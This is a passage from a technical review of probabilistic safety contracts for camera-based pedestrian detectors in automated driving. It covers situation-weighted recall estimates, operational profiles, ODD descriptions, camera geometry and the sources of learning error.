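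Multiplying the frequencies assumes that the dimensions are independent, but weather and time of day often are not. Suppose 2% of driving is in fog and 10% is at dawn or dusk. Multiplying gives 0.2% for fog at dawn or dusk. If half of the driving in fog happens at those hours, the true figure is 1%, so multiplying gives the detector's worst situation only a fifth of the weight it should have. Engineers can avoid this by estimating the frequency of the combination directly.

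In operation, it may be uncertain which situation the car is in. CUBICS then splits each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their current probabilities. If a clear day has a probability of 80% and fog has 20%, a missed person adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-day count and 0.2 to the fog count. It splits successes the same way.

This rule is simple, but it ignores the evidence that a miss provides about the situation. If the detector misses 35% of people on clear days and 75% in fog, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of fog after a miss from 20% to about 35%. The fractional rule keeps the 80/20 belief, so observations made with that belief pull the estimated failure rates for both situations towards the same blended rate of 43%. This overestimates the failure rate on clear days and greatly underestimates it in fog. The rule therefore works best when the car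 can usually identify its situation with confidence.

### What the tests of CUBICS found

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles, with eight situations defined by rain, wind and time of day. They gave each situation a fixed failure rate, highest on wet, windy nights, and started CUBICS with almost complete uncertainty about these rates. By the end, its estimates were close to the true rates. The remaining uncertainty was small for common situations and large for rare ones, as it should be.

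The simulation shows that the method recovers the right answer when its assumptions are true. The simulated failures occurred independently and at a constant rate within each situation, and the current situation was always known. The simulation did not test the fractional update, which reduces to ordinary counting when the situation is known.

The second test used real images. Herd and colleagues trained YOLOv12-Large, a neural network for object detection, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images with labels for weather and time of day. They evaluated it on the 10,000 validation images and treated each labelled person as one trial. The table shows the results for people, first for all situations pooled and then for three situations.

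| Evidence | Found | Missed | Uncertainty u | Expected recall E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

The pooled figure is almost the same as the clear-day figure, so it does not reveal the problem in fog. The fog result is weak evidence, though. The 22 people may come from only a few images, and people in the same image tend to be missed or found together, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the formula gives. Even so, the whole 95% range for fog lies below the clear-day estimate.

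Herd and colleagues recommend improving the model when recall is low and its uncertainty is also low, and running more tests when recall looks adequate but is very uncertain. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, although its expected recall of 0.25 is too low to look adequate. They suggest either keeping the car out of those conditions or first collecting and testing more data from them, and both remedies are still sensible.

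Combining the situations into one guarantee gave an expected recall of 0.6532, exactly the pooled figure. The two figures had to match, because the situation frequencies came from the same test data, and weighting each situation by its share of that data reproduces the pooled total. The match is therefore no evidence that the method works. BDD100K's mix of weather and light also does not represent the conditions of any particular fleet, so a manufacturer would have to supply its own weights before using the result.

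The uncertainty did increase, to about 21 times the pooled value for people and between 15 and 25 times for bicycles, cars and trucks. The value for people was still small in absolute terms, at 0.0017. The formula would give the same uncertainty for about 1,150 observations, compared with the 24,650 in the data. The 95% range widens from about 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Herd and colleagues attribute the increase to situations with little data and to uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

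Part of the increase also comes from dividing the data. Each situation with a large number of observations, n, has an uncertainty of roughly 2/n and a weight of n/N, where N is the total number of observations. It therefore contributes about 2/N, the same as the uncertainty of the entire pooled estimate. With k such situations, the total is about k times the pooled value, even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. The factor of 21 therefore does not measure how misleading the pooled figure was.

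They also varied the base rate, from a pessimistic 0.1 to an optimistic 0.9. The clear-day estimate rose only from 0.6499 to 0.6503. The fog estimate rose from 0.217 to 0.283, nearly seven percentage points, although the paper's text gives the shift as roughly 3%. In an extreme case, the test data contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A plain success rate would be 0%. CUBICS gives an expected recall of one third with an uncertainty of two thirds, so readers can easily see that the estimate comes mostly from the base rate.

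Herd and colleagues also tested what happens when the car misjudges its context. They moved between 0% and 50% of the clear-day evidence into two harder situations, a snowy night with plenty of data and fog at dawn with very little. The estimate for the snowy night rose moderately, while the estimate for fog was sensitive to even small amounts of misplaced evidence. According to the formulas, moving 1% of the clear-day evidence adds about 42 people to the 22 already in the fog count and raises the expected recall in fog from 0.25 to about 0.51.

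Herd and colleagues' formula implies that misplaced evidence lowers the uncertainty for the situation that receives it. In the 1% example, the uncertainty in fog falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate becomes both wrong and more confident. Herd and colleagues instead report that uncertainty grows as more evidence is misplaced, and they conclude that such mistakes mostly reduce the benefit of separate guarantees and do not make them overconfident. CUBICS offers the most over a pooled estimate in rare situations, which are also where it most needs accurate labels.

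CUBICS counts every miss equally, whether the person is close and in full view or far away and mostly hidden, so its recall figures cannot be compared directly with the limits on misses in the previous section. It also gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence, even if performance has since drifted. Herd and colleagues suggest that a perception component's guarantee could serve as evidence for the planner's assumption, but they evaluate only single components and leave composing contracts to future work.

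### Profiles over small regions of the input

Weather and time of day are coarse categories. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, applied the same weighted sum to much smaller pieces. Their situations, called cells, are tiny regions of the input space, each containing images that differ only slightly in their pixel values. They want to know the probability that a classifier gives the wrong label to the next random input, which they write as

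λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of a wrong label within that cell.

The calculation has four steps. The assessors first divide the input space into cells small enough that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on an earlier finding that, in real image collections, images of different classes lie at least some minimum distance apart. The assessors then estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by replacing every collected data point with a small smooth bump and adding up the bumps. Next, they sample slightly altered inputs within each cell and count how often the classifier gets them wrong. Finally, they combine the estimates for all the cells and carry their uncertainty through to the final number.

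In one example, a classifier labels points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. Its average failure rate is 0.30% if every cell counts equally. The rate rises to 0.49% if the cells are weighted by the profile, which states how often inputs fall in each cell, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the border between the two classes, where inputs are also common. The ordinary test error is 1.8%. Of these three figures, only the weighted rate estimates how often the classifier would fail for a user with that profile.

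This exhaustive division is impossible for camera images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and examine only a random sample of cells. They weight each sampled cell by its estimated frequency. If the images already reflect real use, as the method assumes, common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, so the weighting counts their frequency twice.

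Another weak point is how the method chooses the correct label for cells that contain no labelled data. It takes a majority vote among the classifier's own predictions, assuming that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. If the classifier is wrong throughout a cell, the vote will pick the wrong label and the assessment will record no failures there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest detecting such cells or paying people to label them.

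Dong and colleagues tried the method on two robots. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. A hazard analysis linked misclassification to the vehicle coming too close to the equipment. They compared a normally trained detector with one that had adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. The adversarially trained detector was more reliable. The profile was fairly flat, so weighting the cells by frequency made little difference.

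The second was a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. The reliability assessment indicated that the training may have done more harm than good. A detector can respond consistently to small changes in an image and still be wrong about the sign, so an assessment of robustness alone could have favoured the worse detector.

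Both cases cover only the choice of label, but a contract for a braking system must also cover whether the detector puts an object in the right place and reports it in time. The cells help show how fragile a detector is around known images, but a buyer cannot interpret them as road conditions. A contract that names rain and fog is easier to connect to decisions about where and when to drive.

### Where does the profile come from?

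The detector's supplier usually cannot know the profile, because it depends on where the buyer sells or operates the cars. The buyer can estimate it from records of earlier vehicles, traffic counts and weather data. Dong and colleagues suggest using historical data from similar products, adjusted by experts and supplemented with simulated data. They also point out that estimating a profile does not require labeling images by hand. Measuring how often a fleet drives in fog therefore takes much less work than measuring how many people its detector misses in fog.

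Training data are a poor substitute for stated frequencies because developers often balance them, collecting far more night or snow images than a typical driver would encounter so that the network learns those conditions too. Dong and colleagues assume for simplicity that their dataset follows the operational profile, but say that this may not hold in practice. Test results are also tied to one pattern of use. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), which deals with US defence equipment, stresses that operational tests follow particular scenarios and leave limited knowledge of how a system will perform in other circumstances.

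An assumption of one exact profile would also be easily violated, since no fleet will meet exactly 9% of its pedestrians on rainy nights. The contract can instead state a range, for example that at most 20% of encounters occur on rainy nights and at most 5% in fog, with the rest on clear days. The worst permitted profile has both conditions at their limits, and with the recalls above the detector would still find about 61.6% of people. A guarantee of 61% would then hold for every profile in the range, provided the recall estimates are right.

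Stating a range also fixes the refinement problem from the previous section, where a contract for all weather seemed to cover a buyer who needed the same performance in rain. If the assumption is a set of permitted profiles, a replacement contract must permit every profile that the old one did and guarantee at least the same rate for each. A contract that permits only a mix with 10% rain therefore can't replace one written for a buyer who drives only in rain. Monitoring during operation must detect whether the fleet later drifts outside the permitted range.

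### How finely should the ODD be divided?

The formula works only if the failure rate within each situation stays the same from one fleet to another. The rate for "rainy night" may vary, because one fleet may drive on well-lit city streets and another on dark country roads, and the detector's recall will differ between them. Herd and colleagues give the similar example of a detector that may miss people in dark clothing at night, a cluster of failures that their broad categories cannot reveal. Defining situations more narrowly would help, but it would leave less evidence for each one.

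The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of context dimensions. Ten dimensions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of labelled people in the BDD100K evaluation. Most situations would therefore contain no labelled people, and their estimated recall would just be the base rate. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical or factored models, in which estimates for related situations share data. The estimate for rainy dusk could then use data from rainy night and clear dusk, but this would require an assumption about how the effects of rain and darkness combine.

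A situation is worth dividing if the detector performs differently in the two parts and the mix of the parts could change between testing and actual use. If recall is equal in light and heavy rain, separating them does not change the overall recall, whatever the mix. Nor does it if recall differs but every fleet meets the two in the same proportion. Engineers may still want to separate them in the second case, because an average over both can hide a situation that is too dangerous to accept.

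No division of situations accounts for conditions that nobody thought of. The shares in a profile add up to 100% across the listed situations, so omitting wildfire smoke from the list gives it a weight of zero. Herd and colleagues accept this limit and note that all scenario-based methods share it. An "other" category helps only if engineers give it a realistic share and a cautious failure rate, and by definition they have little evidence about either.

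### An average or a minimum?

In an average, good performance in common situations can make up for poor performance in rare ones. In fleet A, the detector could stop finding anyone in fog and overall recall would fall only from 0.640 to 0.637. This drop would hardly matter under a contract that limits the average, but the detector would give no protection to a person crossing the road in fog.

Alternatively, the contract can require a minimum recall in every situation, and then it needs no assumption about how often the listed situations occur. If recall is at least p in each situation, average recall is at least p under any profile, because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term. Conversely, a guarantee that holds under every possible profile must hold under one in which it is always foggy, and likewise for each other situation, so it sets a minimum for each.

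This protection requires developers to gather enough evidence in every situation, including those they rarely encounter, and rare failures can require a very large number of tests. One difficult situation can also make the contract impossible to meet. No camera-based detector will match its clear-day recall in dense fog, so the manufacturer would have to either set a uniform minimum low enough for fog, which would make it useless on clear days, or remove dense fog from the ODD.

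The minimum can differ between situations. A car that slows down in fog needs less distance to stop, so its detector has to find people only at shorter range, where they are easier to see. A manufacturer might also tolerate more camera misses in fog than in sunshine if the car's radar finds the people the camera misses. The manufacturer can therefore derive each minimum from what the rest of the car needs in that situation, as with the numbers in the previous section.

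Developers need to know how often each situation occurs, as well as the minimum for each, to estimate how many people the fleet will miss in a year and to decide whether to spend the next month on rain or on fog. In fleet B, raising recall in fog by 10 percentage points would find 100 more people in every 10,000, while the same improvement on rainy nights would find 300 more. The best contract therefore sets a minimum for each situation, which good results elsewhere cannot offset, and an overall rate under a stated range of profiles.

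Even the minimums depend on a profile within each situation. A recall of 0.58 on rainy nights is an average over drizzle and downpours, lit and unlit streets, and people nearby and far away, so it depends on how often each of these occurs. Dividing the situations further leaves the same problem within the smaller ones, until each situation is a single input. The contract is then the strict one from the previous section, which no trained detector can be expected to meet.

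## Can the assumptions about inputs be written down?

A label such as "rain at night" describes the street, but the detector receives only pixels. Engineers can state an input assumption at several points between the street conditions and the pixel values.

| Where the condition applies | Example of an assumption | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | At least 50 lux of light on the road, at most 10 mm of rain an hour | The operator, who decides when and where the car drives |
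| The sensor | A camera mounted 1.5 m above the road, with noise below a stated level | The camera supplier and the car manufacturer |
| The processed image | 1,280 by 960 pixels after cropping and resizing | The team that writes the image software |

The network's output depends only on the processed image, so conditions on that image are the most precise. An operator can't act on them, though, and needs conditions on things like light and rain. Contracts can link the two kinds of conditions. The camera's contract assumes enough light and guarantees certain properties of the image, and the network's contract assumes those properties.

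The links between the levels are easy to overlook. At dusk, a camera keeps its shutter open longer to collect enough light. If the shutter stays open for 20 milliseconds while the car turns at 10 degrees a second, the image blurs sideways by about 7 pixels with the lens described below. The image may be too blurred to use even though the light, the camera and the steering are each within their own limits.

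### From a lens to a number

Resolution is the easiest property to specify because geometry connects it to the street. In a simple camera model, a person of height H at distance Z appears

h = f · H / Z

pixels tall. Here f is the focal length in pixels, which is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. An 8 mm lens over pixels 0.004 mm wide gives f = 2,000, so a person 1.7 m tall at 100 metres covers 34 pixels. If software halves the resolution to save computing time, f drops to 1,000 and the same person covers 17.

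A wider lens also makes people smaller in the image. With f = 2,000 and an image 1,280 pixels wide, the camera covers about 35 degrees of the scene. Widening the view to 90 degrees with the same sensor lowers f to 640, and the person at 100 metres shrinks to 11 pixels. An assumption about how many pixels a person spans therefore needs to include the field of view.

Suppose tests show that the network meets its guarantee for people who appear at least 30 pixels tall. Nobody can check the assumption "everyone within 80 metres appears at least 30 pixels tall" on an image without already knowing where the people are, but it can be restated as a requirement on the camera. A person's height in pixels is f × height / distance, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the guarantee covers people at least 1.2 m tall, f must therefore be at least 30 × 80 / 1.2 = 2,000 pixels. A technician can check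 this by placing a 2-metre board upright 50 metres in front of the car and confirming that it spans at least 80 pixels in the image the network receives. Measuring in that image also detects any software that shrinks it after it leaves the camera.

Mounting height works in a similar way. On a flat road, the feet of a person at distance Z appear f · c / Z pixels below the horizon, where c is the height of the camera. From a camera 1.5 m above the road, the feet of someone 50 m away appear 60 pixels below the horizon. If the manufacturer puts the same camera in a lower car, 1.2 m above the road, the feet appear only 48 pixels below the horizon, and software that still expects 1.5 m will place the person at 62.5 m. A tolerance on mounting height prevents this, and a mechanic can check it with a tape measure.

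### What the numbers miss

A person can cover enough pixels in an image and still be almost invisible. In fog, the contrast between an object and its background fades roughly exponentially with distance. Visibility of 200 metres means that about 5% of the contrast remains at that distance, so about 22% remains at 100 metres. A coat that differs from the road by 10 brightness levels in clear air would differ by about 2 at 100 metres in this fog. If the random noise in each pixel is around 5 levels, no single pixel shows the person reliably. A network that combines hundreds of pixels may still detect the person, so specifying the ratio of contrast to noise is not enough to determine whether the image is good enough.

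How software resizes an image can also matter, even when the result has the specified size. At 100 metres, a leg 5 cm wide covers one column of pixels. If the training software halves the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, the leg appears at half its contrast. If the car's software instead drops every second column, the leg either keeps its full contrast or disappears, depending on which column it falls in.

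Networks can also pick up traces in an image that people don't notice. A visual encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers that other software can use, for example to find similar images. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that the similarity between these lists depends on the camera model and JPEG compression as well as on what the images show. Such traces can change which pictures rank highest in an image search.

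A detector built on such an encoder could rely on the same traces. If most of the night-time pedestrians in the training data came from one test car, traces of that car's camera would help the network during training and might mislead it in another car. Ramos and colleagues' finding shows that these traces are available for a network to use, but it concerns similarity between images, so it does not indicate how many pedestrians a detector would miss after a change of camera.

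*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* names other hidden influences, including defects in open-source training libraries and unnoticed correlations in the training data. Nobody can write an assumption about a dependency they haven't noticed, but developers can find some of these dependencies by running the same raw recordings through the training software and the car's software and comparing the resulting images pixel by pixel. This would have revealed the two ways of resizing, but not the effect of a new lens, because the recordings were made with the old one.

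Developers again have to either exclude a new lens from the assumption or widen the assumption to include it. They can exclude it by naming the exact part used in training, which is easy to check but rules out replacements that would work just as well. To include it, they can train and test with many lenses and state a permitted range, but the range covers only properties someone thought to measure. Two lenses with the same focal length and distortion may still produce different glare from oncoming headlights.

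### The semantic gap

Even with a perfectly specified camera, the contract must still define what counts as a person, and nobody can do that in terms of pixels. Images of the same woman in sunlight and under a street lamp may share few pixel values, while an image of a life-size poster of her in sunlight may match the first almost exactly. A formula would have to accept both images of the woman and reject the poster. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a pedestrian as an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of pixel values, because the concept belongs to a different level of meaning.

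The same paper uses "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The gap arises when their intentions are more varied than the explicit requirements. The paper gives three causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable; so is the system, including its interactions with people and other machines; and the system takes over decisions from people who understood the context. For example, a driver who has learned to stop for pedestrians will stop for a child on a sledge without a separate rule.

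Testing may not reveal the gap. If the labelling instructions do not mention sledges, labellers may leave the child unmarked, and the test will not count a miss when the detector ignores the child. The measured miss rate can then meet the contract even though the manufacturer would want the car to stop.

Burton considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every input, except in the most trivial uses of machine learning. He proposes constraints on the model's behaviour instead. They include a statement of which characteristics make someone a pedestrian, and limits on distance and misses like those in the contract template. Other constraints can limit how unevenly errors fall across types of input, or require stable results under small changes in lighting and sensor noise. A constraint can also cover the detector's confidence scores, for example by requiring that about 80% of the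 objects it reports with a score of 0.8 are correct.

Together, such constraints form a partial specification, which rules out some wrong behaviour without defining every right answer. Some of them do not require a definition of a person. For example, if testers mirror an image from left to right, the reported people should move to the mirrored positions. This approach, called metamorphic testing, works with unlabelled images. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that it increases the number of possible test cases but does not account for the statistical nature of the system. A detector that never reports anyone would also pass every mirror test, so the contract still needs a limit on misses.

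Engineers can also base a requirement on what people can recognise. They could show volunteers street images containing a pedestrian, with increasing blur, noise or darkness, and record the point at which most volunteers stop finding the pedestrian. The contract would then require the detector to find pedestrians up to that point. This replaces "the image is clear enough" with a measured threshold, and it relies on people's judgement of what a pedestrian is because no formula defines one.

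The threshold depends on how the engineers run the experiment. Someone who studies an image for ten seconds will find more people than someone who sees it for a fifth of a second. Matching human ability also doesn't guarantee safety. If the volunteers and the detector both miss a man in black on an unlit road, the detector has met this requirement, but the car may still hit him. The manufacturer would have to lower the car's speed, add a sensor that works in the dark or exclude such roads from the ODD.

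### Lists of conditions

Engineers can use standard lists of attributes to describe conditions in the world. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, divides an ODD into scenery (such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (such as weather) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the car itself). Each category divides further. For example, scenery includes junctions, and the drivable area includes curves with a stated radius. This British specification, PAS 1883, informed the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying that standard.

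Khastgir includes a rule that anyone who describes the ODD in broad terms must comply with all the narrower attributes those terms include, even those the description omits. A manufacturer that lists "motorways" therefore commits itself to motorways with and without active traffic management. In a contract, a broad term gives a weak assumption, so the supplier has to deliver the guarantee in more conditions.

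Attributes can also depend on one another. Khastgir gives the example of a car with a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. With the 0.5 s reaction time and the braking rates used earlier (6 m/s² in general and 4 m/s² on a wet road), the car needs about 97 metres to stop from 70 mph in the dry and 49 metres from 40 mph in the wet. With the f = 2,000 lens, an adult appears 35 pixels tall at 97 metres and about 70 at 49 metres. The lower top speed therefore gives the network an image of the adult twice as tall in rain, when each pixel is likely to be worse.

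Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, criticises the ambiguous terms in earlier definitions of the ODD and proposes formal definitions. Software also needs unambiguous descriptions. The standards association ASAM (2025) released OpenODD, a data model and a set of machine-readable formats for describing ODDs. It includes rules that admit or exclude particular conditions, and engineers can translate a description between formats, such as from YAML text to a spreadsheet.

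With two such descriptions, a program can check whether the supplier's assumptions cover all the conditions the buyer intends. This is the part of the refinement check that concerns the assumption. If the supplier assumes at most 10 mm of rain an hour and the buyer plans to drive in up to 15 mm, the program can report the mismatch before anyone builds a car. A program can also check whether a particular set of measured conditions falls inside the ODD.

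Neither check shows whether the list contains the conditions that matter to the network. Two streets may both be lit at 50 lux, but on one a bright lamp behind a pedestrian leaves only a silhouette. Khastgir treats all attributes as equally important, which is reasonable in a general list but does not help developers of a camera-based detector decide which to examine first. The standard also leaves test procedures and monitoring requirements for the attributes to others.

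Engineers also have to decide whether the ODD includes conditions that nobody listed. If the description permits everything it does not exclude, wildfire smoke is inside the ODD and the supplier has promised that the detector will work in it. If the description permits only what it lists, smoke is outside the ODD and the supplier has promised nothing about it. This choice settles who is responsible, but a car that cannot recognise smoke will drive into it either way. Khastgir requires ODD descriptions to be extensible, so that stakeholders can add conditions such as smoke when they identify them.

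### Which conditions occur together?

An attribute list can rule out snow at 30 °C, but it cannot express that fog is more common at dawn than at noon. Wiesbrock makes the same criticism of ontologies, formal descriptions of the things in a domain and the logical relations between them. His own example is that summer is warmer than winter, which is a matter of probability and has exceptions.

A Bayesian network can represent such relations in a diagram. Each node stands for a variable, such as season, time of day or visibility, and arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. Each node has a table that lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. Engineers can use the network to calculate the probability that fog explains poor visibility on an October morning, or to generate realistic combinations of conditions for testing.

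The tables quickly become too large to maintain. If visibility depends on five variables with four values each, its table has 4⁵ = 1,024 rows. Splitting "rain" into light and heavy rain adds 256 rows, which all need new probabilities. Wiesbrock instead asks engineers to state how often each value occurs overall and to describe the dependencies as functions. Algorithms then calculate the full network. He demonstrates the approach on automatic train operation, in which a perception system has to detect obstacles on the track.

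The functions strongly affect the result. In the previous section's example, 2% of driving is in fog and 10% is at dawn or dusk. From these figures alone, driving in fog at dawn or dusk could make up anything from 0% to 2% of the total. The function that links time of day to fog sets one value in this range, so it is an assumption that needs support from weather records.

Other engineers had already used Bayesian networks to analyse vehicle safety. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, 2022) describes several examples, including BayesianSafety, a tool by Maier and Mottok that combines environmental influences, machine learning and causal reasoning.

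### What happens if someone changes something?

Bayesian networks describe which conditions tend to occur together, but engineers often need to know what will happen if they change one of them. For example, Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but that a safety argument needs to establish how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse.

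Two lenses can have very different recorded miss rates even if replacing one with the other would have no effect. Suppose a fleet's detector misses 30% of pedestrians by day and 50% at night with either lens. Cars with the old lens mostly work nights, so 80% of their encounters with pedestrians are in the dark, compared with 20% for cars with the new lens. The recorded miss rate will then be 46% for the old lens and 34% for the new one. Replacing the old lenses would prevent no misses, though a manager who saw only these rates might expect it to prevent many.

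The recorded rate for each lens is

P(miss | lens) = Σ P(light | lens) · P(miss | lens, light),

where the sum runs over day and night. To predict the effect of fitting a particular lens to every car, engineers need

P(miss | do(lens)) = Σ P(light) · P(miss | lens, light).

The term do(lens) means that someone sets the lens deliberately, which leaves the share of driving at night unchanged. The second formula gives 40% for both lenses and is correct only if light alone affects both which lens a car has and how many people its detector misses. If the cars with the old lens also work in a district where more people wear dark clothing, the diagram must include clothing.

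A Bayesian network can support this kind of reasoning if its arrows represent causes. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) builds such networks from data and expert knowledge and proposes measures of how strongly one factor influences another. It compares the method with fault tree analysis, an established technique that traces an accident back to combinations of failures.

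*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou et al., 2026) proposes a broader description. Its structural causal world models cover the environment, the wider context and the system's internal state, and define the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. They combine logical constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in a form that software can check. Zou et al. intend the models to help close the semantic gap and to provide a basis for analysing hazards, verifying probabilistic guarantees and monitoring the system during operation.

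One shared model could also prevent misunderstandings between teams. Zou warns that perception software, simulators, monitors and safety cases may each use a different interpretation of uncertainty or operating limits. If the simulation team defines rain as more than 2 mm an hour and the monitoring team defines it as wipers switched on, evidence from the simulator may not apply even when the monitor reports that conditions are within limits.

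In a structural causal model, an equation calculates each variable from its direct causes, usually with a random term for everything else. The formula h = f · H / Z is a simple case. Engineers can set f to 1,000 to calculate how halving the resolution changes a person's height in the image. They can also work backwards from a minimum of 30 pixels to a requirement on the lens, as in the example with the board. Zou and colleagues describe propagating requirements through the model in a similar way.

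Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with driving examples that focus on hazard analysis and deriving safety requirements. Such examples can show how engineers would use a model, but finding out whether it reveals more hazards than an attribute list or a fault tree would require comparing them on the same system. The model also depends on its equations. Optics provides good ones for the path from the street to the image, but no comparable equation exists for the path from the image to the network's output, so engineers have to estimate that part from tests. Any unnoticed dependence on a lens or an image filter would be missing from the model.

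## What does it mean to assume that machine learning can reach the required performance?

An engineer who specifies, before a detector is built, that it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians is assuming that someone can train a detector to meet that limit. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* lists this performance potential as an assumption, although it concerns the component rather than its environment. Test results replace the assumption once the detector is finished. Until then, the manufacturer may be choosing cameras and brakes based on the assumed miss rate.

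### What has to exist

A contract is consistent if some implementation of it can exist, but a contract can pass this check even when no learned component could meet it. Suppose a contract requires the detector to report a person completely hidden behind a van, and to report nobody when the space behind the van is empty. This contract is consistent because a correct output exists in each case. But the camera delivers the same image in both cases, and the network gives the same answer to the same image, so no amount of training can produce a network that meets the contract.

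Performance potential is therefore a narrower claim than consistency. It requires that a network of the chosen type, using only the available input, can meet the acceptance criterion for P(G | A), and that developers can find this network by training with data and computing power they can obtain.

### Four sources of error

Learning theory splits a trained model's error along the same lines. Let R be the share of people a detector misses when its confidence threshold keeps ghosts at their permitted rate. R* is the lowest value that any detector could reach with these images, and R_H is the lowest for any network of the chosen type. R_n belongs to the network of that type that best fits the n training examples, and R_T to the network that training actually delivers. Then

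R_T = R* + (R_H − R*) + (R_n − R_H) + (R_T − R_n).

| Part of the error | Typical cause | Does more data of the same kind reduce it? | What else can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible, R* | A van hides the person, or labellers disagree about what counts as one | No | Another viewpoint, several frames, clearer labelling rules |
| Approximation, R_H − R* | The network is too small or discards fine detail | No | A larger or different network |
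| Estimation, R_n − R_H | The training examples are too few to show the general pattern | Yes | A simpler network, or knowledge built into it |
| Optimisation, R_T − R_n | Training settles on a poor solution | Not by itself | Longer training or better settings |

Suppose a pilot detector misses 14% of people, and the four parts of that error are 4, 2, 6 and 2 percentage points. Unlimited data would remove the 6 points due to limited data and leave 8%, still above a limit of 7%. Meeting the limit would also require a larger network or better training.

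The parts are not independent, because more data lets developers use a larger network without fitting it to noise, which can indirectly reduce approximation error. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* explains that a very complex model may learn irrelevant noise in a simple task, while a simple model may ignore relevant relations in a hard one. The split also assumes that the training examples come from the operational profile. If the training images come only from streets without wheelchair users, for example, adding more of them will not teach the network to find wheelchair users.

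### How much of the error is irreducible?

Occlusion, where something hides part of a person, makes detection much harder. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector tested on KITTI, a collection of driving images, missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of visible ones. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that hiding any single body joint significantly raised the miss rate.

Some of those extra misses are avoidable. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists results from 2018 to 2022 on CityPersons, a set of city street images. For people less than 65% visible, the detectors' average miss rates ranged from 53% down to 33%. All the detectors were tested on the same images, so at least 20 percentage points of the worst detector's miss rate were avoidable. A newer detector, *DensePed-Lite* (2026), also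 improved on its baseline mainly by detecting partly hidden people that the baseline missed.

Human performance gives another bound. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016), experts marked pedestrians in single video frames, shown in random order so that movement could not help them. When detectors found about 95% of people, they made ten times as many errors as the experts. Most of those errors were avoidable, since the experts had used the same images. By 2020, *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* judged performance on that data set to be close to saturated. Expert performance is only a lower limit on what is achievable, however, because a network may also find people the experts miss.

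Disagreement between labellers can also limit measured performance. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) compared repeated labels for the same images in LVIS, which covers 1,203 object categories. They estimated that contradictory labels limit the achievable mean average precision to between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100. The best models already scored near the top of that range, and Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concluded that the models' capacity was sufficient.

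That conclusion does not carry over directly to pedestrians. The LVIS score includes very strict tests of where a box's edges lie, and that precision matters little to a braking system. Zhang and colleagues had two people label about 10% of their test images and required only that matching boxes overlap by half; the results differed by a single box. With a stricter overlap of 80%, even the experts scored badly, because the original labels assumed that people move in a straight line and ignored how they bob up and down as they walk.

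### Learning curves

Before collecting a full data set, developers can train pilot models on increasing numbers of images and plot the error. They often fit a curve of the form

R(n) = c + a·n^(−b),

where c is the floor that more data cannot lower. Some of the formulas collected in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of such curves, add a separate term that shrinks as the model grows, which makes it possible to estimate whether a larger network or a larger data set would help more.

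Extrapolation is risky because curves with very different floors can look alike at first. The table compares two invented curves, where n is the number of images in thousands. The first, 30·n^(−0.25), has no floor, while the second, 8 + 22·n^(−0.37), never drops below 8%.

| Training images | Misses, no floor | Misses, 8% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2,000 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 4,000 | 21.2% | 21.2% |
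| 8,000 | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3% | 9.7% |

The first curve reaches a 7% limit at about 340,000 images and the second never does. Up to 8,000 images they differ by less than half a percentage point. A test on 1,000 pedestrians is too imprecise to distinguish the curves in that range, because its standard error is about 1.2 points at these miss rates.

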